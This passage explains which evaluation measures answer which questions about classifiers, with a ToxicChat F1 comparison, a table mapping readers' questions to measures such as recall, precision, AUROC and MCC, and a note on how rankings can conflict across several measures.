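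On ToxicChat, the newer model in the follow-up paper had an average F1 of 69.3, against 68.0 for ARBITER. Averages this close do not establish a real difference on their own, but a paired test might, because both models were tested on the same prompts.

### Which measure answers which question

Different readers need different parts of the report.

| Reader's question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many of the events will it catch? | Recall, with an interval |
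| How many harmless cases will it flag? | False-positive rate, or false alarms per 1,000 cases |
| It has raised an alarm. How likely is the event? | Precision at the prevalence in use |
| It has raised no alarm. How likely is the event? | Share of positives among unflagged cases, at the prevalence in use |
| Is it worth using at all? | Net benefit, compared with flagging everybody and flagging nobody |
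| Did it do worse on the second test set than on the first? | Recall and false-positive rate on each set |
| Which model ranks cases better, before anyone chooses a threshold? | AUROC, or recall at a false-positive rate that users can afford |
| Can I trust the probabilities? | Calibration plot |
| Which search system is better, when nobody can count the true negatives? | Precision and recall, with F1 as a summary |
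| Which judge is best for telling two similar models apart? | MCC at the prevalence in those models' outputs |

Hand and colleagues warn that reporting several measures may leave no clear winner. In one of their examples, the ranking of four classifiers changed radically across ten measures. Comparing classifiers in pairs by how many measures each wins can even produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A reader who starts from one of the questions above avoids this problem, because only one or two measures then matter. Researchers who must name a single winner should choose the question before they see the results.
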